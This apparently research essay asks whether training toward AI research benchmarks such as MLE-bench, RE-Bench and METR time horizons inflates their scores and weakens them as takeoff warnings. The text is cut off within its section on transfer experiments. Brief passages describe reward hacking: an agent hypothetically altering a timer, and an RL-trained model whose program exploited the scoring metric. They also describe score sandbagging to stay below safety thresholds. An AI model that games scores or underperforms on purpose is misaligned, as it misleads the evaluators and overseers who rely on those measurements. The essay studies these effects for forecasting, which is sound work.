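# Does Training Toward AI Research Benchmarks Weaken Them as Warnings of Takeoff?

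## The benchmarks and how their scores came to serve as warnings

AI research benchmarks test AI agents on tasks drawn from the work of building AI systems. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to retry after a failed attempt. Tasks can include training an image classifier, speeding up numerical code or repeating the experiments in a published paper. Three of the best-known benchmarks are OpenAI's MLE-bench and PaperBench, and RE-Bench from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

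Forecasters and AI companies read rising scores on such tasks as a sign that AI may soon speed up its own development. The companies also train their models to do this kind of work well, partly because code can be checked automatically, which makes training easy. So nobody can tell from a rising score alone whether the model has become a better researcher or has become better at the kind of task the benchmark contains.

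### Takeoff and the search for early signs

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines AI research and development (AI R&D) as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, from collecting data and devising algorithms to designing better hardware. Takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up this work so much that capabilities grow far faster than before. As early as 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that building a machine smarter than any human would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

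In a takeoff, AI systems would take over a small part of AI research and speed the whole up a little, say by 20%. The faster research would yield better systems, which would take over more of the work, and the speed-up would grow to tenfold and then a hundredfold. Whether this would happen is disputed. The extra research may yield too little improvement to sustain the loop, in which case capabilities would level off even though machines did most of the work. Some activities may resist automation and limit the overall speed. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous and left the last tenth at human speed, research would go only ten times faster. Or each advance may require a new kind of human contribution that AI cannot yet supply. Toner and colleagues drew these scenarios from a July 2025 workshop of company researchers, officials and forecasters, and found that the participants could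 not agree on which was most likely. Toner and colleagues also doubt that evidence gathered beforehand will settle the question, since people on each side can explain away the other side's data.

Early signs matter because a takeoff would leave little time to react, and much of it could happen out of sight, since companies use new models internally before releasing them. Records of that use would show automation directly, but companies seldom publish them. The records also lag behind what models can do, because people adopt a tool only once it can do the job. The argument for treating benchmarks as leading indicators is that they can reveal an ability before anyone relies on it, and outsiders can reproduce the scores.

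Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI R&D in four levels: software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then having ideas, then setting the direction of research. In January 2026 they knew of several benchmarks for the lowest level, a few for the second, and none for the top two. Full automation requires all four, so anyone who forecasts takeoff from benchmark scores is inferring performance at the upper levels from performance at the lower ones, perhaps with the help of how quickly models have advanced so far.

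### What an agent does in MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) takes its tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The researchers started from 5,673 finished competitions, screened 586 by hand and kept 75. They estimated that, excluding model training time, an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of these in under two hours, 38 in two to ten hours, and 15 in more than ten hours.

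The agent receives the competition's description and data, a computer with one graphics processor, and 24 hours. It writes code, trains models, looks at the results and revises, then submits a file of predictions for test cases whose answers it has not seen. It can check whether the file has a valid format before submitting, but not how well the predictions score. Grading code then scores the file with the competition's own metric and ranks it on the leaderboard of the original human contest, and the rank decides the medal. The top 10% earn at least a bronze in contests with a thousand teams or more, and the top 40% do in contests with fewer than a hundred. The main score is the share of attempts that win a medal of any colour. This is a demanding measure, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

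All of this material is public, including the posts in which winners explain their methods, so a model may have seen the solutions during training. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues looked for such contamination in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They measured the probability that the model's base version assigned to the text of each competition's page and its most popular discussion posts, a rough sign of whether it had seen them before, and found no relation to its performance. They also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide their origin. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts on the rewritten versions and 8.5% on the originals. This is decent evidence about one model from 2024, but they don't claim that it applies to later ones. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model could already continue several rows of the dataset from a well-known Kaggle competition.

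Kaggle problems also come with a clear statement, clean data and a fixed metric, whereas in real AI R&D, working out the problem and the metric is often part of the job. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, but they believe that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. The benchmark's value as a warning depends on that inference.

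RE-Bench is smaller and closer to the daily work of an AI laboratory. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR released it in 2024 with seven environments, each an open-ended problem in research engineering, such as making code for a graphics processor run faster. The agent starts with a working but mediocre solution and tries to improve it. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong solution prepared by the designers scores 1, so an agent that beats the designers' solution scores above 1. Evaluators can also compare an agent's result with those of skilled people on the same problem, because 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, or about ten per environment. Such detailed comparison limits the number of tasks, and with only seven, a model that has learned one type of problem unusually well noticeably raises its average.

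*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to actual research. It asks an agent to reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference without using the original code. For each paper, the designers worked with one of its authors on a rubric that breaks the replication into small requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. The agent never sees the rubrics. Once it has finished, the evaluators run its code from a clean start on a fresh machine, so that they can tell real outputs from results the agent typed in. A language model then marks each requirement as met or not met, because human graders would need tens of hours per attempt. The model's marks matched those of human experts fairly well. The score is the weighted share of requirements met. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the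 best of three attempts.

### From scores to a time horizon or an index

Medal rates and rubric scores cannot be compared directly, and a benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon to address both problems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

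METR starts from a suite of tasks with known human times. Kwa and colleagues used 170, made up of the seven RE-Bench environments, 97 tasks in software, security, machine learning and general reasoning, and 66 tiny ones that take a person seconds. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228, of which 31 take eight hours or more. For most of the tasks METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The agent then makes several attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the task's length:

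P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting that chance to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × e^(−1.39/β), which Kwa and colleagues found was about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

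METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the result. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the agent is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. The agent can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours, because the human times come from people new to the project and the tasks have clear criteria for success. Results also vary widely within the suite. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

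The estimate also depends on the method. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) wrote that the mix of tasks often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In a re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

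The data also stop determining h once a model completes most of the longest tasks, because h then lies near or beyond the end of the suite. With the 228 tasks, METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new round added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

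A capability index gets to a common scale without any human times. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners can compare pupils who sat different exams as long as the exams overlap enough. For every model and benchmark, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

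where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. The curve has the same shape as METR's. The difference is that METR measures difficulty with a stopwatch, whereas Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from nothing but the models' scores. Its scale is a convention that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, both of which have a difficulty of 145.4. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Near the top or bottom of either curve, a change in capability hardly moves the score, so a benchmark does little to distinguish the models that have nearly solved it. The index then relies on harder benchmarks.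 It is based only on scores, so if developers train toward many of its 41 benchmarks at once, it will record the resulting gains as a rise in general capability.

### What people do with the scores

Forecasters extrapolate benchmark scores. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend in time horizons and projected that AI would reach tasks of a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Toner and colleagues find the steadiness of that trend unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts. Forecasters can also watch for changes in a trend's slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, says one purpose of the method is to detect rapid acceleration, such as automated AI R&D might cause.

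Developers use low scores to rule out a dangerous capability. If a model does far worse than human experts on short, well-defined engineering tasks, it is very unlikely to be able to run a research programme, and its developer can argue that the strictest precautions are not yet necessary. Once scores are high, developers can no longer make this argument and need some other kind of evidence, although a high score does not show that the danger is present.

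The remaining use is to trigger an action that a developer has promised. Leading companies publish safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to measured levels of capability. The MLE-bench and PaperBench papers both name OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as frameworks where their results could be used. A score, or a judgment based partly on scores, can therefore determine when a company tightens its security or holds back a model.

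### How scores rise under pressure

Once a number carries that much weight, people have reasons to move it, and companies have commercial reasons to do so anyway. Optimization pressure is any effort that pushes a score up. It works through several channels:

- Contamination: the benchmark's tasks or their solutions end up in the model's training data.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) on similar tasks: developers train the model by reward on tasks that resemble the benchmark's and have automatic scores.
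- Scaffold tuning: engineers adapt the software around the model to the format of the benchmark.
- Selective reporting: developers publish their best results and leave out weaker ones.
- Exploiting the scoring code: the agent finds a way to a high score that bypasses the work.

The scaffold and the number of attempts can each change a score by a factor of two or more, so a percentage reported without them can easily mislead. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o won medals in 0.8% and 4.4% of competitions under two general-purpose scaffolds, and in 8.7% under one designed for Kaggle competitions. OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted.

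RL is probably the most important channel, and it is the hardest to observe from outside. At the 2025 workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new RL environments, which are training tasks with automatic scores. Epoch AI notes that laboratories have explicitly targeted programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up similarly. Most of the tasks in MLE-bench, RE-Bench and METR's original suite also have automatic scores, so they resemble the tasks that suit this kind of training.

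METR keeps most of its tasks private and has people review any run that looks like an exploit. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of 646 PaperBench runs for forbidden web pages and gave a zero to the ten that had used them. Such measures work against copying and cheating, but they don't address the effect of practising thousands of similar problems. It is not obvious that they should, because practice is also how models acquire real skill. Likewise, a good scaffold may only bring out an ability that the model already had. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that companies track these benchmarks, concludes that raw scores can show automation getting closer without showing how far away it still is.

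Training toward AI research benchmarks could weaken them as warnings of takeoff in two ways. One is early saturation, where the best models reach the top of the scale while still well short of automating research, so scores stop moving when a warning would be most useful. The other is benchmark-specific gains, which do not carry over to other work of the same kind. These can set off a false alarm, and a few false alarms may teach people to ignore a real one. If the gains do transfer, however, the same training makes AI better at AI research, and the rising scores are an accurate warning of something the training helped bring about.

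## Theory: how optimization changes what a score means

A benchmark result mixes research ability with other things. A simple sum helps in working out how the mixture behaves:

x = C + B + ε

C is the model's real capability at AI R&D. B is benchmark-specific skill, such as familiarity with how Kaggle lays out its problems. ε is noise, which includes luck on individual attempts and in which tasks ended up in the suite. Because a percentage score has a ceiling, the sum passes through the same logistic curve that the ECI uses, with x in place of capability and α as the slope.

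A time horizon has no such ceiling if the suite contains enough tasks that are too long for the model, so the logarithm of the horizon can stand in for x directly.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses almost the same sum, in which a measure equals the true goal plus a discrepancy. Splitting the discrepancy into B and noise helps here because developers can raise B year after year, while noise goes up and down.

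### How inflation changes a trend

If training on familiar kinds of task has doubled the measured horizon of every recent model, the whole line on a logarithmic chart moves up by one doubling and keeps its slope. Someone who extrapolates the line gets the growth rate right but predicts that it will reach any given threshold one doubling time too early. At METR's long-run trend that is about seven months, which is a tolerable error. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) said that the slope of the long-run trend and the date at which it reaches a working month matter much more than the exact horizon of any one model.

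Inflation distorts a forecast more when it grows over time. As an illustration, suppose the real horizon doubles every 7 months and benchmark-specific skill adds a further factor of 2 each year. The real horizon then doubles 12/7 = 1.71 times a year. Inflation adds one more doubling, so the measured horizon doubles 2.71 times a year, or once every 4.4 months. If both start at 12 hours, reaching a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings, which is about 17 months for the measured horizon and 27 for the real one. When the measured horizon reaches 167 hours, the real one is about 63 hours, or a week and a half of work.

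The table compares this case with three others. All four are illustrative, have a real doubling time of 7 months, and start when the measured horizon is 12 hours.

| Inflation | Measured doubling time | Months until the measured horizon is 167 hours | Real horizon at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 27 | 167 hours |
| Constant factor of 2 | 7 months | 27 | 84 hours |
| Grows by a factor of 2 a year | 4.4 months | 17 | 63 hours |
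| One jump by a factor of 2 on the way | 7 months, apart from the jump | 20 | 84 hours |

A one-time jump in measured horizons is easy to mistake for acceleration. If a new training method doubles horizons once, the trend has the same slope before and after the jump, but any line fitted across it is too steep. The doubling time appears to be 3.2 months over a six-month window that contains the jump, and 5.4 months over a two-year window. The error shrinks as the window lengthens, but a forecaster who wants an early warning has to use short windows.

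A trend can bend even without training toward the test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the mix of tasks or benchmarks may explain why METR's time horizons and the ECI both seemed to speed up in 2024. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones that probably separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Steady progress would then produce a steeper line once models had finished the short tasks, and the line does steepen at about that point. In the ECI, the change coincided with the arrival of many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which the new reasoning models were strongest. Benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, showed no acceleration.

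Lewis calls this far from conclusive, and the same pattern would appear if reasoning models really had sped up progress. But the pattern weakens the argument that the two indicators confirm each other. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, advise policymakers to combine several imperfect signals because no single one is definitive. Combining signals helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and benchmarks that developers all train toward may have the same error.

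Noise seldom creates a false trend over several years, though it can over a few releases. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Some errors are also biased in one direction. Where METR had no successful human attempts at a task, a researcher estimated its length, and about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably have times that are too high, which especially inflates the horizons of the most capable models. METR found that correcting for this might cut the leading 50% horizons by around 30%, but couldn't rule out anything between no cut and 60%. This kind of error grows as models become more capable, even if nobody trains toward the benchmark.

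The model also assumes that the logarithm of the horizon is the right measure of capability, which Lewis disputes. On METR's suite, solving another 6% of the tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so the same results look like steady progress in tasks solved and exponential progress in horizon length. If the horizon in minutes measured capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all previous progress in AI. A threshold of 167 hours means the same thing on either scale, but extrapolating toward it or calling a bend in the curve an acceleration requires choosing a scale first.

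### Saturation as a loss of information

The logistic curve also determines how much precision a benchmark loses near its ceiling. If p is the current chance of success on a task, a small gain in ability raises p by αp(1−p) times the gain. The result of a single attempt has a variance of p(1−p). The information the task supplies about ability is the square of αp(1−p) divided by this variance, or α²p(1−p). Information adds up across tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total.

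Suppose, for illustration, that a model has the same chance p of solving each of 75 tasks, the number in MLE-bench. At p = 0.5, the total information is 75 × 0.25 = 18.75 (in units of α²), and the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.23/α. At p = 0.95, the total information is 75 × 0.0475 = 3.56, and the standard error is 0.53/α, about 2.3 times as large. Matching the precision at p = 0.5 would then take about 395 tasks. At p = 0.99, the standard error is five times as large as at p = 0.5.

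This is hard to see in the raw score, because its sampling error shrinks from 5.8 percentage points at p = 0.5 to 2.5 points at p = 0.95. Results therefore look steadier as they become less informative about ability. The loss is easier to see in a time horizon. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, as Kwa and colleagues found, one standard error in the ability estimate in this example corresponds to a factor of 1.3 in the horizon at p = 0.5 and 1.85 at p = 0.95.

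Time horizon estimates near the length of a suite's longest tasks also become sensitive to results that should not matter. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record was now strictly better. The change made the best-fitting curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

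Competition makes the loss worse, because the true differences between leading models shrink as developers catch up with one another, while noise and benchmark-specific skill need not shrink. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) derives a formula for a similar problem in scientific publishing, where reviewers check some papers thoroughly and judge the rest on appearances. If q is the share they check, and r is the variance of the error in their other judgments divided by the variance of true quality, then the correlation between score and quality is 1/√(1 + (1−q)²r). With r = 1 and no checks, the correlation is 0.71. If the true differences halve, r rises to 4 and the correlation drops to 0.45. Checking half of the cases brings it back to 0.71. For AI research benchmarks, a thorough check would mean watching the model do actual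 research, which costs far more than running a benchmark.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people put pressure on them to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is too blunt a description of benchmarks because it leaves out how the measure fails and by how much. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, which often occur together.

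Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever someone selects on an imperfect measure, because high scores come partly from noise. A developer might save 20 versions of a model during training and release the one with the best MLE-bench score. Even if all 20 were equally good, with a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the 75 tasks, the winner's score would be about 11 points above its true level on average. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of measure avoids this effect. The effect is predictable, though, and fresh runs of the chosen version would expose it.

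In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. This can happen because people fitted too simple a relationship to a narrow range of observations, or because the underlying process changes. Wind speed, for instance, rises regularly with height only up to the top of the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The relationship between time horizons and real-world ability may also fail beyond some length. METR's earlier tasks were all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve other people, as METR notes. A model could reach a measured horizon of a month on self-contained tasks and still be unable to run a month-long project in a laboratory. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, considers this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour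 changes sharply as optimization increases.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between a measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests were correlated partly because some pupils were better at taking tests, so once every pupil has had the training, one score predicts the other less well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar failure in language models. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but a model that learns to write longer answers does not become more informative as a result. In AI R&D, an engineer could build a Kaggle-specific scaffold that always tries a standard set of methods and blends their predictions. Medal rates would rise, but they would be a weaker measure of how well the model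 itself could plan an experiment.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party whose goals differ from those of the people relying on the measure. That party may be the AI agent, which might alter the timer on an RE-Bench-style task that rewards fast code and leave the code slow. It may also be the developer, who can benefit from a high score on a research benchmark because it attracts customers and investors, or from a low score on the same benchmark because it can keep the model below a warning threshold in the developer's safety framework. Giving the model a weak scaffold or few attempts can lower the score without any falsification, so that it understates what the model can do.

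How badly a measure fails depends on how large the discrepancy between it and the goal can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, so that huge values are very rare, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls to zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If it follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's distribution, the correlation can turn negative. By their rule of thumb for that case, even a measure with a correlation of 0.99 can mislead anyone who selects more strictly than the top 14%. Practice on similar problems probably gives many models moderate benefits, which resembles the normal case. An exploit in the scoring code gives a few models an enormous benefit unrelated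 to skill, which looks more like the power-law case.

### Which failures cause false alarms and which cause missed ones

Growing inflation naturally leads to false alarms. In the worked example, a developer that had promised to act when the measured horizon reached one working month would act about ten months before the real horizon reached that length. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers of this type, such as an AI system's ability to complete software projects of several weeks on its own. A one-time jump can also cause a false alarm because it resembles the start of a takeoff. Regressional and causal Goodhart can cause one too, and so can adversarial Goodhart when somebody wants the score to be high.

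Saturation causes missed alarms. If the best models already solve 95% of a benchmark when research starts to speed up, the score can rise by five points at most, which is hard to tell from noise. An adversarial effort to keep scores low also causes missed alarms. A benchmark can also miss a change because it measures something else. Lewis believes AI coding agents have already transformed software engineering, with some engineers saying they no longer write code by hand. METR's time horizons nevertheless stayed on trend throughout that change.

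A missed alarm can also occur when score inflation stops just as real progress speeds up. Suppose inflation has made a real doubling time of 7 months look like 4.4. If developers use up the easy benchmark-specific gains in the same month that the real doubling time falls to 4.4 months, the measured doubling time stays at 4.4 and the chart shows no change, although real progress has sped up by more than half.

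People who expect inflated scores may also dismiss a true alarm. The numbers here are invented, but the effect is general. Suppose AI R&D has a 10% chance of starting to accelerate in a given year, and the measured trend steepens in 90% of the years when it does. If the trend also steepens in 5% of the other years, a steeper trend means a 67% chance of real acceleration. If inflation raises that 5% to 50%, the chance falls to 17%, so dismissing the steeper trend would usually be right.

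That observer would be reasoning correctly, so urging people to take benchmarks more seriously is unlikely to fix the problem. A real doubling time of 4.4 months with no inflation produces the same chart as a real doubling time of 7 months with inflation of a factor of 2 a year. Because the chart fits both explanations equally well, it gives people no reason to change their minds about which is true, and they will keep their earlier beliefs unless they see some other kind of evidence.

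### The argument that training to the test builds the skill

So far this section has treated B as separate from real capability, but there is a serious argument that for AI research benchmarks it mostly isn't. Much of AI R&D is machine-learning engineering, such as training models, working out why a run failed and making code faster. MLE-bench and RE-Bench consist of such tasks, so a developer that trains a model on thousands of these tasks is teaching it to do that work.

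The usual objection to teaching to the test comes from schools. Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational measurement at Harvard, explained it in an interview with Eduwonkette (2008), *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?* A test samples a small part of a large body of knowledge and skill. When the stakes are high, teachers concentrate on what the sample covers and neglect the rest, so scores rise faster than learning. Koretz stressed that this happens even when every question is well chosen, and some of the most serious cases came from a Kentucky programme that had built its tests around explicit standards.

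The objection is weaker when developers cannot see the benchmark's tasks. Most of METR's tasks are private, so developers cannot train a model on them directly and have to train it on the same general kind of work. If the training tasks were varied enough, they would cover much of the domain that the benchmark samples from. C and B would then rise together, and much of the apparent inflation would be real capability.

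Takeoff also doesn't require skills that transfer to law, medicine, or even ordinary software projects with unclear requirements. Many AI R&D problems can be scored automatically, for example by how fast a piece of code runs or how well a small model predicts text after a fixed amount of training. A model that excelled only at problems with a clear metric could still speed up that part of the research. Developers would put the gains into the next model, and might use it to write more training tasks. If this is right, a narrow score on AI research tasks is a better warning of takeoff than a broad measure of general ability.

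*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a benign case in which the goal keeps growing under optimization even though the measure becomes less informative. Let the goal and the discrepancy between it and the measure both follow normal distributions, with variances a and b (where a is larger than b) and covariance c. Among candidates whose measure exceeds a high value m, the goal then averages about m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the goal rises on average by four-fifths of any gain in the measure, however far the optimization goes. The correlation between measure and goal among these candidates still falls to zero as m rises. Benchmark scores could likewise stop ranking the leading models reliably while still correctly showing that all of them are improving.

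The proof concerns selecting high scorers from a fixed population. Training creates new models, so the proof can only suggest what training might do. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found an opposite case, where optimizing the measure drives the goal toward its minimum. This happens when the discrepancy has a heavy tail and is largest where the goal is small.

Skill at well-defined engineering may not extend to having good ideas or choosing a research direction, which also counts against the optimistic view. So does evidence from education. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) reports that, in many studies, scores on a test typically rise after officials attach consequences to it, while scores on other tests of the same subject often rise much more slowly or not at all. Schools are a rough guide to AI training, though, because a teacher has a fixed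 number of hours and must drop something to make room for drill, while a developer can add training on new tasks without giving up the old ones.

In the worked example, the disagreement is about how much of the extra factor of 2 a year is real. The working-month milestone is 17 months away if all of it is real and 27 months away if none of it is. The answer depends on transfer, which developers and researchers can measure by training a model on some tasks and testing it on different ones.

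### Signs that would separate inflation from real gains

If a model's gains are benchmark-specific, its performance should drop on new tasks of the same kind. But new tasks may also be harder, so the comparison needs a control, such as older models with less of the relevant training. If the newest model's score drops much more than theirs, inflation is the likely reason. *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains* (Koretz and McCaffrey, 2005) explored a related approach in educational testing, adapting a statistical check for whether particular questions behave differently from the rest of a test. A sudden improvement on a few familiar items, without a matching improvement elsewhere, would be suspicious.

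METR has made a simple version of the comparison by leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of its enlarged suite. This changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, in either direction. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, whose five tasks in the suite are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization problems in general. It thinks the case mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

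That explanation is plausible, and it shows the limit of comparing performance on public and private tasks. The comparison can detect contamination, which Transformer's *Against the METR graph* considers a serious problem for METR's original suite because it would raise performance on some tasks and leave others unchanged. But heavy practice on optimization problems would improve performance on public and private tasks alike, so detecting its effect requires new tasks that differ in type as well as content.

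A drop in scores under a changed format would be another sign. Evaluators could keep the underlying problem but, for example, replace the usual metric with an unusual one, supply different tools, or describe the goal as loosely as a colleague would. In the interview with Eduwonkette, Koretz cited the testing specialist Audrey Qualls's standard that pupils who have really learned something can cope with "unfamiliar particulars". GPT-4o's unchanged results on the rewritten MLE-bench descriptions are weak evidence here, because the tasks were still Kaggle tasks with Kaggle scoring.

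Both of these signs have a drawback. Testing agencies compare one year's pupils with another's by repeating some questions or trying questions out in advance, and Neal points out that repeated questions and predictable formats also make coaching possible. Benchmark designers face the same problem, since keeping their tasks lets developers learn what kinds of tasks to expect, but replacing them all at once means the new scores can't be compared with the old trend. Running old models on the new tasks makes the comparison possible again, but only while those models remain available.

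A widening gap between benchmark results and real work would be the most direct sign that scores are becoming more inflated. If the gap stayed constant, with models always doing half as well on real projects as on the benchmark, the scores would be too high but their trend would still be accurate. Kwa and colleagues ran three supplementary experiments on somewhat more realistic tasks and found little evidence of a slower trend, though they could not rule one out for the work needed to automate software engineering jobs. The gap could also widen even if every measured gain were genuine. According to METR, doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because more capable agents fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

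Finally, two developers' models may have equal scores but differ in how well they do research. If one does much better on unfamiliar tasks, or speeds up its developer's work much more, at least part of the other's score is benchmark-specific. This comparison works only if the developers have trained toward the benchmark to different degrees. If all the leading developers train equally hard on research tasks, their models will keep their proper order on the benchmark, but every score will be too high. Neal describes the equivalent case for the American graduate admissions test, where coaching may teach few lasting skills but scores can still rank applicants correctly, as long as stronger applicants find the test-taking tricks no harder to learn.

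## Training experiments: how far gains carry over

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained models on machine-learning engineering tasks, and their results give some direct evidence on transfer. The experiments differ mainly in how similar the test tasks are to the training tasks, and most of the test tasks closely resemble them.

These groups trained open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the models whose scores worry forecasters. Their results are only indirect evidence of what the same training does to a leading model.

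### Practising on the test itself

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on each of 12 MLE-bench competitions. Each copy wrote a plan and a program, the program was run, and its score from MLE-bench's own grader became the reward. Training continued until the reward stopped rising, which took one to three days per competition on eight graphics processors. The same grader then scored the final 128 programs, and the best score counted as the result.

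The gains were large. In a competition to identify the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment, the untrained model scored 0.027 and the trained copy scored 0.596, both under AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, scored 0.448 under the same scaffold. Yang and colleagues report that the trained copies beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 8 of the 12 competitions and had 22% better results on average.

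The comparison favours the small model, which had thousands of graded attempts at the very problem it was competing on, while MLE-bench's normal rules let an agent check only the format of its file. Taking the best of 128 programs adds some luck, and Yang and colleagues chose the 12 competitions because the small model could already produce a valid file for them. None of this undermines their argument, which is about how best to use computing power on a given problem. But their main results score each copy of the model only on the competition it practised, so they don't measure transfer. The lesson for forecasters is that a model far too weak to do research can produce a frontier-level score on a particular MLE-bench task after training on that task.

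In an early version of the tweet competition, the reward also led the model to settle on a program that trained nothing. The program implemented the competition's metric, a measure of word overlap, and searched each tweet for the text that scored best. Yang and colleagues then gave partial credit for steps such as loading the data and training a model. They had a frozen copy of the original model insert the print statements that earned this credit, because they expected a model in training to fake its own.

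### Synthetic tasks built from the same benchmark

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, train agents on tasks that differ somewhat from the test tasks. RL needs many attempts, and a program written for a real Kaggle competition took 196 seconds to run on average, mostly because the datasets are large. Their method, SandMLE, therefore replaces the competitions with small imitations of 50 to 200 examples each, on which a program takes about 14 seconds.

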